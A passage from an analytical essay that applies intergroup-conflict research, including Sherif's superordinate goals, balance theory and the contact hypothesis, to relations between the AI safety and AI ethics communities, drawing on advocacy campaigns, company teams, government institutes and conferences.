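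The requirement for a series of goals is easier to judge. Opponents of preemption fought the budget clause, the defence bill and the June draft within about a year, and these similar threats gave the same organisations repeated occasions to cooperate. But Sherif's prediction is about superordinate goals, and three shared goals in a row would not have the same effect if neither side needed the other to achieve any of them.

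### Blocking and drafting

To block a bill, the members of a coalition only have to agree that it is bad, and each can have a different reason. Repeating the campaign also takes little new negotiation. Demand Progress' *Letter Opposing AI State Preemption* (2025), written against the defence bill, reuses a passage about the industrial revolution and the automobile from the letter the signatories had sent in May.

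People drafting a bill have to make choices that people signing a protest letter can avoid. For example, a threshold of 10^26 training operations covers the most capable models but leaves out most hiring software. Safety and ethics groups writing a single bill would have to decide whether to cover both, and each might have to accept a provision it cared little about to win the other's support. They would depend on each other far more than the signatories of a letter do.

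In practice, drafting may not bring the groups together either. The FRONTIER Act came out of seven weeks of comments on the June draft, but the groups appear to have sent them to the sponsors, who decided what to change. Trahan's office describes working with Public Knowledge to meet that group's objections, but does not describe any talks between Public Knowledge and the safety groups. When legislators do the bargaining, each group depends on them and has little need to deal with its rivals.

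Groups drafting a bill also have something to compete for, because a bill can cover only so many subjects before it loses votes. The Leadership Conference complained that civil rights had been left out. Realistic conflict theory predicts more hostility when one side's priorities become law at the expense of the other's. A coalition that only opposes legislation can put off deciding whose priorities to include.

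Blocking therefore seems to build less interdependence than joint drafting would, but it also carries less risk. This is an inference from the theory and a handful of cases, since no one seems to have compared the two kinds of campaign directly. A legislator who wanted to create a real superordinate goal could tell both communities to agree on one text and promise not to introduce a bill that only one of them supports. The experiments by Worchel and others suggest starting with a modest bill, because an early failure could make former competitors blame each other.

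### Whether cooperation reaches researchers

Most of the people in these fights are advocates, lawyers and lobbyists. DAIR, Data & Society and AI Now employ researchers who publish on AI ethics, so their signatures came from within the ethics community. The safety signatures on the two letters came from advocacy groups such as Encode, ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI. A safety researcher who studies the inner workings of models could easily have missed the whole campaign.

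Sherif did not try to reconcile the boys through their leaders alone, because he thought that leaders who moved too far from their group's attitudes would lose their followers. He expected leaders to have more freedom once the members themselves were working towards a joint goal. Researchers do not choose advocacy groups and need not follow them, so these groups can cooperate across the divide between AI safety and AI ethics more easily than the boys' leaders could. But this also means that their cooperation gives researchers less reason to change their minds.

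No study seems to have measured what members of either community thought of the other before and after a joint campaign. The lists of signatories are a poor substitute, because an organisation can miss a letter for reasons unrelated to goodwill, such as a deadline or a disagreement over one sentence. DAIR signed in May 2025 but not in June 2026, AI Now signed only in June 2026, and Data & Society signed both times. Encode and ARI signed only the first letter, although they campaigned against the same draft in 2026.

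Hostility has not disappeared. *Whose Safety?*, which ties the AI safety community to eugenics, came out in 2026, after the victory over the moratorium. One paper cannot show that the campaign had no effect, because its authors may not have taken part. A fairer test would compare researchers who worked on a campaign with colleagues at the same institutes who did not, and would question both groups before the campaign began. Otherwise, the campaign could look more effective than it was if the researchers who joined it were already friendlier to the other community.

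## Common opponents

A common opponent is a third party that two groups both see as working against them. Unlike groups with a superordinate goal, these groups may want entirely different things. For example, a company that lobbies against every AI law opposes both a safety group that wants tests for bioweapons risk and an ethics group that wants audits of hiring software, even if neither group cares about the other's bill. Common opponents are therefore easier to find than superordinate goals, but the groups have less reason to stay together once the opponent loses or gives up.

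*Common-Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) reviews economists' attempts to explain why a common enemy increases cooperation. One explanation is that a threat makes each party's effort more critical. Suppose that a hostile bill fails if eight senators turn against it, and that the safety and ethics communities can each persuade nine senators, with no overlap. Either community could block the bill alone, so each is tempted to leave the work to the other. If lobbyists raise the number needed to 15, both communities have to act, so the stronger opponent has turned a shared goal into a superordinate one. If the number rises to 20, they would lose even together and have little reason to try.

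### Why Sherif rejected the method

Sherif judged the common-enemy method effective in the 1949 camp, although by Bazar's account the peace was only temporary. Sherif left the method out in 1954 because he thought uniting some groups against others leads to "larger and more devastating conflicts in the long run". Sherif and colleagues likewise objected in their Robbers Cave report that the method means "widening the area of conflict".

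A joint campaign against AI companies might improve relations between the AI safety and AI ethics communities but worsen their relations with the people who build AI systems, some of whom are safety researchers.

### When outside threats unite and divide

People have long believed that outside conflict makes a group more cohesive. In *Conflict and Cohesion*, Stein (1976) reviewed research from four disciplines and concluded that this was "not uniformly true" and that the effect depended on other conditions. Later experiments have identified some of these conditions.

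The most favourable results come from Flade, Klar and Imhoff (2019), in *Unite against*. They showed people a series of speakers and statements, then asked who had said what. Someone who sorts speakers by race will tend to confuse one Black speaker with another rather than with a White speaker. People made fewer of these errors when the speakers had discussed a common threat, such as terrorism or disease, than when they had discussed daily life. The effect appeared for race in two American studies (183 and 144 participants), for gender in a German study (101), and for Jewish and Arab speakers in an Israeli study (168). In a piece for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Flade notes that the speakers did not have to cooperate or share a goal. However, memory errors show how people sort others into groups, and people can pay less attention to a group boundary without liking or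 trusting those on the other side.

Perceived scarcity appears to weaken the effect of a common threat. Miao, Liu and colleagues ran two studies on pandemics and one on earthquakes for *Unity or Estrangement Under Crises*. A common threat increased cooperation between groups when people thought resources were plentiful, but had less effect when they thought resources were scarce. If this holds for researchers, a hostile lobby would do less to unite the AI safety and AI ethics communities when they believe they are competing for a fixed pool of grants.

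A common enemy can also make division worse. In *An Online experiment during the 2020 US–Iran crisis*, Jahani, Gallagher and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,670 American Republicans and Democrats. They randomly assigned each person to read about ancient drawings, Fourth of July celebrations, or a combined threat to the United States from Russia, Iran and China. Participants then estimated what share of recent immigrants had been to college, and could earn more by being accurate. They saw a very different estimate from a bot presented as a member of the other party, and could revise their own.

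Republicans who had read about the foreign threat moved less towards the "Democrat's" estimate than Republicans who had read about the drawings. Democrats showed no significant difference. The article about the Fourth of July did not have this effect, so being reminded of being American does not explain it alone. Republicans who took part after American forces killed the Iranian general Qassim Suleimani, midway through the study, were also less open to the other party's estimate than those who took part before, whichever article they had read. That comparison is weaker, because the two groups may have differed in other ways.

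Jahani and colleagues suggest that when hostility is already high, people may see their rivals as allies of the enemy. Their data fit this explanation but do not prove it. Reading about the threat made Republicans identify more strongly as Americans, without making them identify more with Democrats. An ethics researcher who already believes that AI safety serves the companies might likewise trust safety researchers less after reading about company lobbying.

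Leaders may be able to prevent this. *Us And Them* (Schwartz and Tierney, 2025) used survey experiments on the threat from China and found that a vivid threat reduced polarization among Americans only when combined with agreement among policymakers. The combination also made the public more willing to violate norms on the use of force against China, which supports Sherif's warning about wider conflict.

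Such unity may be brief. In Gallup polls since the 1950s, Republicans and Democrats differed slightly less in their approval of the president during international crises, but about half of this effect was gone by the next poll, usually a week or two later.

### Balance theory

The proverb "the enemy of my enemy is my friend" is one prediction of balance theory, which the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in 1946. Heider argued that people tend to like those who share their attitude to a third person or thing, and feel tension when their likes and dislikes do not fit together. In *Structural Balance: A Generalization*, Cartwright and Harary (1956) expressed this mathematically by giving each friendly tie a value of +1 and each hostile tie a value of −1. A group of three is balanced if the product of its three ties is +1.

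If the AI ethics and AI safety communities are both hostile to an AI company, their ties to it multiply to (−1) × (−1) = +1. The triad is balanced only if the tie between the communities is also +1, so the theory predicts friendship between them. If safety researchers are instead on good terms with the company because it employs them, the product is (−1) × (+1) = −1, and the triad is balanced only if the tie between the communities is −1.

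| AI ethics and the company | AI safety and the company | Tie between the communities that balances the triad |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile (−1) | Hostile (−1) | Friendly (+1) |
| Hostile (−1) | Friendly (+1) | Hostile (−1) |
| Friendly (+1) | Hostile (−1) | Hostile (−1) |
| Friendly (+1) | Friendly (+1) | Friendly (+1) |

The prediction that the two communities will become friends therefore fails when safety researchers depend on the company and ethics researchers oppose it. In that case, the more ethics researchers dislike the company, the more reason they have to dislike safety researchers too.

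Many safety researchers distrust the companies they work for, so a single positive or negative sign cannot describe the relationship. Cartwright and Harary explain that Heider counted belonging, ownership and similar associations as ties, in addition to liking and disliking. A safety researcher who works at OpenAI and disapproves of its conduct therefore has a positive tie to the company through the job and a negative one through the disapproval. An ethics researcher who notices the job may see the safety researcher as the company's ally, while the safety researcher, thinking of the disapproval, sees the two of them as fellow critics.

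Adding a fourth party shows how a common opponent could also split AI safety. Suppose that ethics researchers and independent safety researchers are both hostile to a company, and that the independent researchers are friends with safety researchers who work there and are loyal to it. The triad of independent researchers, company researchers and company has a product of (+1) × (+1) × (−1) = −1, so it is unbalanced. Changing a single tie can fix this in three ways:

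- The company's safety researchers turn against it, perhaps by resigning.
- The independent researchers make peace with the company, which puts them at odds with AI ethics.
- The independent researchers fall out with their friends at the company and side with AI ethics.

Only the first brings all of both communities together. The third gives AI ethics some new allies but divides AI safety.

Evidence for the theory is mixed. In *Structural balance in complex networks*, Vaccario, Górski and colleagues (2026) find it strongest for triads and weakest for whole networks, and show that results depend on how researchers measure balance. For example, *Structural Balance in Real-World Social Networks* (2024) cites two analyses of relations between countries after the Second World War. One found high balance, while the other found no movement towards it. The paper also cites work by Rawlings and Friedkin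 on people living in the same housing communities, where friends of friends tended to be friends, but enemies of enemies did not.

Balance theory's prediction that two parties with a common opponent will become friends is among its less reliable ones. A weaker version of the theory drops this prediction and treats three mutually hostile parties as stable. Under that version, AI ethics and AI safety could both oppose the same company indefinitely without becoming friends.

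### Researchers who work for the companies

Some people in AI safety have proposed the technology industry as a common opponent. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, a 2024 article by a self-described member of the AI safety community, contrasts the communities' budgets with the industry's. According to investigations by Corporate Europe Observatory, two thirds of European legislators' meetings about AI in 2023 were with companies and trade associations. The article also accuses companies of profiting from the quarrel. Its main example is that Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, urged people to focus on current problems instead of "speculative future risks". Clegg's advice resembles the Distraction Argument against AI safety, but it does not show that Meta set out to divide its critics.

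Many ethics researchers already regard the large companies as their main adversary, some from experience. Gebru left Google in December 2020 during a dispute over the Stochastic Parrots paper. Google called the departure a resignation, but Gebru calls it a firing. Google fired Mitchell two months later. *Whose Safety?* treats the companies and the AI safety community as parts of one problem.

The ties between them are close. Dario Amodei, lead author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, later worked at OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn, who helped found the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round.

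Safety researchers give several reasons for working at these companies. They can study the most capable models before release, with computing power that few universities can afford. They can influence how a company trains and tests a model, and object from inside if it neglects safety. Anthropic has described its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

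Critics reply that acting on this reasoning adds another competitor to the race and lends the companies credibility. Employees also risk their salaries and shares when they object. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team on controlling superintelligent systems, resigned in May 2024, said that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. A safety researcher may see this as an act of principle, while someone who opposes the whole industry sees a move from one AI company to another.

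AI ethics also depends on companies. Croak led responsible AI at Google, and Mitchell joined Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models. Hugging Face signed an industry letter with Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others against "premature restrictions on open models", according to EMARKETER's *Tech alliance over open-source models could lower costs and reduce vendor lock-in*. Google and OpenAI signed a few days later, but Anthropic did not. A safety researcher who fears that anyone could misuse a powerful open model would see the signatories as opponents. An ethics researcher who wants outsiders to be able to inspect models might agree with the signatories on this issue, as Mozilla did when it warned about SB 1047. The companies are therefore a common opponent for safety and ethics researchers only on some issues.

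### Lobbies, accelerationists and officials

Political committees funded by the industry are a more specific opponent. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single national framework to replace differing state laws, and this could remove protections that each community values. But in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. A safety researcher at Anthropic can therefore oppose Leading the Future without opposing their employer. An ethics researcher may object to the funding of both groups because they think AI companies should not pay to influence the rules that govern them.

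Of the possible common opponents, only accelerationists openly call both communities enemies. In a 2023 manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among hostile ideas. Few researchers in either community depend on accelerationists for work, so balance theory should apply easily here. Yet some ethics researchers see AI safety and accelerationism as related. Gebru and Torres trace effective altruism, longtermism and the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to the same bundle of ideologies. On that view, safety researchers and accelerationists are related groups in a dispute, and opposing one is no reason to befriend the other. Jahani and colleagues proposed a similar mechanism, in which people link a rival to the common enemy.

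Officials in the Trump administration have also dismissed both sets of concerns. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety. That July, the president signed an order against "woke AI", which presented diversity and inclusion as a threat to the accuracy of AI systems. Both communities had reason to resist the administration's attempts to override state AI laws.

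Politicians are harder to treat as permanent opponents, though, because legislation needs votes. Senator Blackburn, a Republican, helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws. A safety group that hopes to win Republican support for testing frontier models may avoid attacking the party, while a civil rights group may be unwilling to stay silent about discrimination to gain that support.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

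*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) is the clearest recent statement against a common opponent. Its signatories condemn a corporate "race to replace" people and an "influential fringe" that would alter or replace humanity. They call for legal liability for developers, limits on monopolies and criminal penalties for some executives. They also want a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

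Whittaker's signature on the declaration illustrates how a common opponent can unite people with different aims. Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a co-founder of AI Now, had mocked fears of existential risk as a ghost story in 2023. She signed alongside Tegmark, staff of the Center for AI Safety, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. She need not have changed her mind about extinction to sign, since someone who objects mainly to corporate power could support most of the text.

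The breadth of the coalition makes it a weaker sign of reconciliation between the two research communities. The signatories include trade unions, evangelical leaders, Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. No one would conclude from their signatures that Bannon and Rice now like each other, and the same caution applies to Whittaker and Tegmark. The list of organisations contains many safety groups, including Encode, ControlAI and Pause AI, but not AI Now, DAIR or Data & Society. The text does not mention bias or discrimination, which may explain why those institutes are missing, though they may have had other reasons or never been invited.

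By 2026, prominent people in both communities recognised unaccountable corporate power and the campaign against state AI laws as common opponents, but they had not agreed on whether companies that employ safety researchers count as opponents. There is also no good evidence that having common opponents has changed how the communities speak of each other; *Whose Safety?* came out in the same year as the declaration.

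## Intergroup contact and shared workplaces

Contact theorists hold that prejudice fades when members of two groups deal with each other in person and on good terms, so they would expect little from an ethics researcher and a safety researcher signing the same declaration without meeting. The two groups can meet at some AI companies and government institutes, which employ both. People from both communities have also advised on the International AI Safety Report and attended IASEAI's conferences. How much this contact could reduce prejudice depends on how well it satisfies Allport's conditions, and on how effective contact is even when those conditions are met.

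### Allport's hypothesis

Gordon Allport published the contact hypothesis in *The Nature of Prejudice* in 1954. Earlier studies had suggested that White Americans became less prejudiced after the desegregation of housing and workplaces. Allport did not think that just any contact would do this. Casual encounters could confirm what people already believed about another group, and without something deeper, Allport warned, "the more contact the more trouble". Contact should reduce prejudice under four conditions:

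- **Equal status.** The groups have the same standing within the situation, even if one has more prestige outside it.
- **Common goals.** Both groups want the same result from the encounter.
- **Cooperation.** Members work together towards that result instead of competing.
- **Support from authorities.** Leaders, laws or customs favour the contact.

A common goal is a weaker requirement than Sherif's superordinate goal, because the groups do not have to depend on each other to reach it. However, Sherif's definition does not require equal status or the approval of leaders.

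Thomas Pettigrew, a student of Allport's, later proposed four ways contact could work, as Lowe (2025) recounts in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* People may correct false beliefs about the outgroup, adjust their attitudes to match their new behaviour, make friends, and question the norms of their own group. For example, an ethics researcher on a joint project might learn that a safety colleague also worries about biased policing tools, and then wonder why other ethics researchers talk as if no safety researcher does.

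### From correlations to random assignment

The evidence that made the contact hypothesis famous comes from *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006), which combined 515 studies covering about 250,000 people in 38 countries. In 94% of the studies, people with more contact were less prejudiced. The average correlation was −0.21, equivalent to a difference of 0.43 standard deviations in prejudice. Pettigrew and Tropp concluded that contact usually improves attitudes to the whole outgroup, that Allport's conditions help but are not essential, and that the result did not come from tolerant people seeking contact.

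Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, were less confident. They pointed out that 71% of the earlier studies were surveys and another 24% compared people with and without contact but did not assign them at random. Only 5% were experiments, and eight of those measured results at least a day after the contact began. A survey can show that people with outgroup friends are less prejudiced, but it can't show whether the friendships reduced their prejudice.

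They therefore collected every randomized study they could find that measured outcomes after a delay of at least a day. The 27 studies had an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, almost as large as in the older research. But the larger studies found weaker effects, which suggests that some small studies with disappointing results were never published. Three of the studies had pre-analysis plans, in which researchers commit to a method before they see the data. Those three averaged an effect of 0.016, compared with 0.451 for the others.

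Two newer reviews deal with this problem in different ways. Lowe searched 2,483 registrations of planned studies, found 41 completed contact experiments with 39,623 participants, and counted only the outcomes the researchers had named in advance as primary. Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, combined 61 experiments on in-person contact, registered or not, and used all their main outcomes.

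The table shows the average effects. The last column expresses each effect as the number of people, out of 100 without contact, who would have less favourable attitudes than the average person with contact. This assumes that attitudes follow a bell curve. If contact had no effect, the number would be 50.

| Review | Studies | Effect in standard deviations | People out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006 | 515, mostly not randomized | 0.43 | 67 |
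| Paluck, Green and Green, 2019 | 27 randomized | 0.39 | 65 |
| The same, with pre-analysis plans | 3 | 0.016 | 51 |
| Lowe, 2025, contact alone | 25 preregistered | 0.08 | 53 |
| Lowe, 2025, contact combined with other measures such as training | 22 preregistered | 0.13 | 55 |
| Clochard, 2026 | 61 randomized | 0.29 | 61 |
| The same, registered studies only | Fewer than half of the 61 | 0.15 | 56 |

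Both reviews find that contact helps on average and that registered experiments show smaller benefits. The registered results deserve more weight because the researchers had less freedom to choose a favorable outcome. These results suggest that contact moves the average person up only three to six places in a ranking of 100 people.

The effects also vary widely around the average. Lowe estimates that about a quarter of future contact programmes would make relations worse. Long exposure does not guarantee a benefit either. Elwert, Keller and Kotsadam (2023) randomized the seating of 2,395 students in Hungarian schools, so that some sat for months next to a classmate from the Roma minority. Lowe reports that they detected no effect on discrimination or on friendships between the groups.

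### Do the four conditions help?

The reviews give little support to contact theorists who might reply that most of this contact did not meet Allport's conditions well enough. Lowe found that the 14 in-person experiments that met all four conditions had a slightly smaller average effect than the full set. Clochard paid online participants to rate how well each experiment met the conditions. Experiments rated higher on support from authorities had larger effects, those rated higher on common goals had smaller effects, and equal status made no clear difference.

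These comparisons are weak evidence against Allport, because the experiments differed in many other ways. Researchers who work with groups in severe conflict may take more care over the conditions, which would make good conditions look ineffective. Clochard offers another explanation, that researchers may have written up studies that lacked a strong common goal only if the effect was large.

Experimenters can get a clearer answer by varying one condition and keeping the rest the same, and Lowe describes two such experiments. In one, Greene and colleagues paired supporters of rival political parties in Mexico for a ten-minute task. They told some pairs that both people's answers would count equally towards a reward, and others that only one person's would. Both kinds of contact made people more tolerant at first, but the effect lasted only for pairs whose answers counted equally.

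In a factory in West Bengal, Arkadev Ghosh assigned Hindu workers to all-Hindu teams or to teams with Muslims. Some teams did assembly-line work that needed constant coordination, while others did work that needed little. Mixing reduced output only on the tasks that needed constant coordination, and it tended to improve Hindus' attitudes to Muslims only on those same tasks. This fits Sherif's emphasis on mutual dependence better than Allport's list of conditions for successful contact. A manager who judged the mixed teams by their output would have separated them on the tasks where contact tended to improve attitudes.

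### Football in Iraq

*Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) tested contact between groups whose grievance was more serious than in most contact experiments. The Islamic State drove about 100,000 Christians from their homes in 2014, and many of them believed that their Muslim neighbours had been complicit. Mousa invited amateur Christian football teams in two northern cities to join a two-month league, and 42 of roughly 45 took part. Each team had to accept three extra players, also displaced by the Islamic State, and a random draw decided whether these were Christians or Muslims.

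The league largely met Allport's conditions. Teammates had to cooperate to win, the rules gave newcomers about as much playing time as other players, and local Christian leaders endorsed the league. Because both kinds of team received three newcomers, Mousa could separate the effect of playing with Muslims from the effect of playing with strangers.

| Behaviour of Christian players | Effect of having Muslim teammates |
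|---|---|
| Willing to join a mixed team next season | +13 percentage points |
| Voted for a Muslim on another team to win a sportsmanship prize | +26 percentage points |
| Trained with Muslims six months later | +49 percentage points |
| Attended a mixed social event | No detectable effect |
| Used a voucher at a restaurant in Muslim-majority Mosul | No detectable effect |
| Gave $1 to a mixed charity instead of a Christian one | No detectable effect |

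The first three effects are large, and they did not come only from habit, since 15% of the mixed teams went on to recruit Muslims from other teams or from the neighbourhood. But the tolerance did not extend beyond the league. Players with Muslim teammates were no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbours and blamed Muslim civilians for Christian suffering as much as before. They did agree more that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary.

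Mousa could have missed a modest effect on behaviour towards strangers, because some outcomes had as few as 183 players. Travelling 40 minutes to a restaurant in Mosul also takes more effort than voting for a footballer. Still, Lowe found a similar pattern across the experiments that measured both kinds of outcome. Effects on attitudes and behaviour towards the outgroup in general were 0.14 to 0.20 standard deviations smaller than effects on measures that included people the participants had met.

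One possible reason is what psychologists call "subtyping", treating a likeable member of the outgroup as an exception. An ethics researcher who shares an office with a considerate safety researcher might conclude that this colleague is unlike the rest. Meeting more safety researchers could make that conclusion harder to sustain. Lowe, Ghosh and two colleagues tested this idea by having Hindus work for six days either with the same Muslim or with a different one each day. Working with a single partner produced stronger social and economic ties, while working with several did more to change beliefs about Muslims. Neither changed how participants behaved towards Muslims in general.

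### Cricket in India

Lowe (2021), in *Types of Contact*, compared playing with members of other groups to playing against them. Mousa's experiment was not designed to make this comparison, because all the Christian players in the league could meet Muslims as opponents. Lowe randomly assigned Indian men from different castes to cricket teams or to a control group that did not play. Some teams contained one caste and others several, and teams were also matched against each other at random. The amount of contact each player had with other castes was therefore random, both as teammates and as opponents.

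Men with more teammates from other castes made more friends and traded more efficiently across caste lines, and they favoured their own caste less. When they picked players for a future match, those whose teammates all came from other castes chose about 50% more men from other castes. Having more opponents from other castes generally had the opposite effect, though Lowe described these estimates as imprecise in a later review. Overall, playing in the league still reduced the differences in how men treated their own caste and other castes.

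Lowe also varied the pay. Some teams earned money for their joint performance, while in others each man earned money for his own, which gave teammates a reason to compete. Having teammates from other castes helped about equally under both schemes. This suggests that rivalry within a mixed team need not undo the benefit, provided the team has a common goal. The result is encouraging for research teams, whose members compete for promotion and credit even when they share a project.

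Many public meetings between AI safety and AI ethics researchers resemble a match between opposing teams. Organisers of a debate on whether extinction risk is a distraction, for example, put one community on each side and invite the audience to pick a winner. If the cricket results carry over, such a debate could leave the speakers further apart, whereas writing a paper together would bring them closer.

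### When contact goes badly

*Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact* (Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) combined 238 samples totaling 152,985 people and examined good and bad experiences separately. Positive contact was associated with less prejudice and negative contact with more, but the association was stronger for negative contact. The difference was especially large where people could avoid the other group and wanted to. Most people report more good encounters than bad ones, so the good ones may still outweigh the bad overall. These are mainly associations, and prejudiced people may be quicker to regard a meeting as unpleasant.

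In Paolini and colleagues' account of avoidance, people who enjoy a first meeting come back and gather more experience, while people who dislike it stay away and never correct their impression.

Suppose that 100 ethics researchers each meet a safety researcher, and that any such meeting has an 80% chance of going well. If those who have a bad first meeting leave, about 20 people will know AI safety only from a bad experience. If everyone has to attend five meetings, only about six will have had mostly bad meetings. The safety researchers are equally pleasant in both cases, so the extra hostility comes from the freedom to leave.

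A workplace has an advantage over a conference in this respect because colleagues on a project have to keep meeting, though this can also leave people unable to get away from a hostile team.

Keeping groups apart can also increase discrimination. Paluck, Green and Green describe an experiment by Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren, who gave young Christian and Muslim men in Nigeria 16 weeks of computer classes. Mixed classes did not reduce prejudice. Men in them did discriminate less than men in single-religion classes, but this was because men in the single-religion classes had begun to discriminate more than men who took no class. Lowe found no general pattern of this kind in the five experiments that allow the comparison. The Nigerian result is still a reason to ask whether a laboratory staffed only by safety researchers, or an institute staffed only by ethicists, makes its members less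 friendly towards the other community.

### AI companies

Several leading AI companies employ people who work on the concerns of both communities. In December 2023, members of Anthropic's societal impacts team published tests of whether the company's Claude model treated people differently by race, gender or age in decisions such as loan approvals. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), produced by Google DeepMind, is one of the clearest examples of joint work. It covers alignment and loss of control alongside privacy, manipulation and unequal access. Its more than 50 authors include the safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton, as well as Laura Weidinger and the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who work on the ethics of present systems.

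People can work for the same company without working together. Before releasing a model, a company may have one team test it for bias and another test whether it could help someone build a weapon. The teams have a common goal, a safe release, but each can finish its tests alone, and an editor can combine the results in one document. Contributors to a long report may also write their chapters separately.

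The teams depend on each other more when they must agree on how a single model behaves. Suppose the safety team wants the model to refuse more questions about dangerous pathogens. The ethics team finds that the stricter filter also blocks ordinary health questions, mostly from people who write in a second language. The company can release only one filter, so the teams have to find a version that satisfies both. Their work would then resemble the coordinated factory work in West Bengal, and would bring similar friction and perhaps similar benefits.

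Equal status is harder to judge from outside. Job titles are a poor guide, because a team's standing depends on its budget, its share of computing power and whether it can delay a release. Even a team with a well-known mandate may have few of these advantages. In 2023 OpenAI promised Jan Leike's team on superintelligence a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. When Leike resigned the next year, he wrote that the team had at times been "struggling for compute".

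Support from leaders has been unreliable for both kinds of work. Microsoft disbanded its ethics and society team in early 2023, though it kept other staff working on responsible AI. Meta broke up its responsible AI team later that year, and OpenAI dissolved Leike's team after he left. These cuts weaken the case that companies are a good setting for reconciliation, since contact under Allport's conditions needs leaders who protect it. The cuts could also give the two communities a shared grievance against management, but that is a different mechanism from contact.

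### Government institutes

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The institute's early plans for testing models included effects on society alongside misuse and autonomous systems, which gave both AI ethics and AI safety researchers a reason to work there. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Researchers could still study some social effects of AI there. But the authorities had publicly excluded a central concern of AI ethics from its remit, which would have given any ethics researchers who stayed less reason to feel equal to their safety colleagues.

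The US government placed its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which already worked on matters close to AI ethics. NIST had published guidance on bias in AI in 2022, and its 2023 framework for managing AI risk treats fairness as one feature of a trustworthy system. In April 2024 the government appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI alignment researcher, as the new institute's head of AI safety.

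The news site VentureBeat had reported a month earlier that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment. Its anonymous sources said the staff feared that Christiano's ties to effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity. This dispute resembles hostility between groups more than most workplace disputes do, because the staff objected partly to an affiliation. But the sources did not identify the critics as AI ethics researchers, and people who care about a standards agency's neutrality might object to anyone from a movement with a strong agenda. The staff also objected before they had worked with Christiano in the new post, so their objection is not evidence that contact failed.

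The institute had little time to serve as a test of intergroup contact before the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. New instructions to its outside research partners dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them, withdrawing the authorities' support for the vocabulary of both communities.

### The International AI Safety Report

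Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated experts to advise on the first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who had signed both 2023 open letters, chaired the work of 96 experts. The senior advisers included Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, who warn of losing control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan and Alondra Nelson, better known for work on the limits of present systems and their social effects. The report covers bias and loss of control in the same chapter, as two kinds of malfunction.

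The report meets two of Allport's conditions better than most companies do. It had strong official backing, and its contributors shared the goal of producing a single text that governments would trust. Equal status is less certain. The title uses the name of one community, and the chair, who had the final say, is closer to that community than to the other.

Whether contributors needed each other depends on how they worked. An adviser can comment on a draft without speaking to another adviser, and when experts disagree, the writers can record both views. Recording both views is a sensible way to summarize science for governments, but it removes the pressure to reach agreement. If two people had to agree on every sentence about a disputed risk, they would have more contact and depend on each other more, but they would also have more chances to quarrel.

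### IASEAI's conferences

IASEAI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025 and its second a year later. Its name includes both safety and ethics, and its leaders openly want the two communities to meet. Roytburg and Miller, whose study of the divide appeared in the conference proceedings in July 2026, describe it as "explicitly positioned at the intersection" of the fields. The Allport condition that the conferences meet most clearly is support from authorities.

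They do less well on the others. One researcher who spoke to Bo and colleagues felt that the safety groups had more money and presence there, which suggests unequal status, though this is only one interview. People who attend talks have no joint task, and neither did the boys at Robbers Cave when they watched films together. Anyone who dislikes a conversation can also walk away and skip the next conference, and Paolini and colleagues found that bad experiences were most damaging when people could leave like this.

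Organisers could easily change this by pairing a reviewer from each community and asking both to agree on which papers to accept. The pair would have equal votes, a common task and a deadline, and neither could decide alone. This would be a much better use of contact theory than another reception, although two reviewers who argue for weeks over what counts as good evidence might end up liking each other less.

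### Google and Timnit Gebru

Google's break with Timnit Gebru in December 2020 is the best-known conflict between an AI ethics researcher and an employer. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led the company's Ethical AI team. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the Stochastic Parrots paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and set conditions for staying. Google treated this as a resignation. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work and had not gone through review in time.

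The dispute was mainly with an employer. Managers at a company that was building large language models blocked the paper, which criticized such models for their cost, biases and energy use. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that AI safety researchers demanded its withdrawal. The sides also did not form along the boundary between the two communities. More than 2,000 Google employees from many parts of the company signed a letter of protest. Samy Bengio, the senior researcher who managed Gebru, publicly supported her and left Google the following year.

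The case shows that a company's ethics team can't count on equal status and support from authorities when its findings threaten a product. A safety team whose findings delayed a release could face the same problem. The case is not evidence that contact between AI safety and AI ethics fails.

The case may have indirectly affected relations between the communities. An ethics researcher who concluded from it that AI companies silence their critics would have reason to distrust anyone who stays at one, including safety researchers. In November 2022, Gebru published an article in *Wired* accusing effective altruists of promoting a dangerous kind of AI safety. The article criticizes the movement's ideas and wealthy donors, and does not show that the break with Google caused her objections.

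### Why friendly mixed teams prove little

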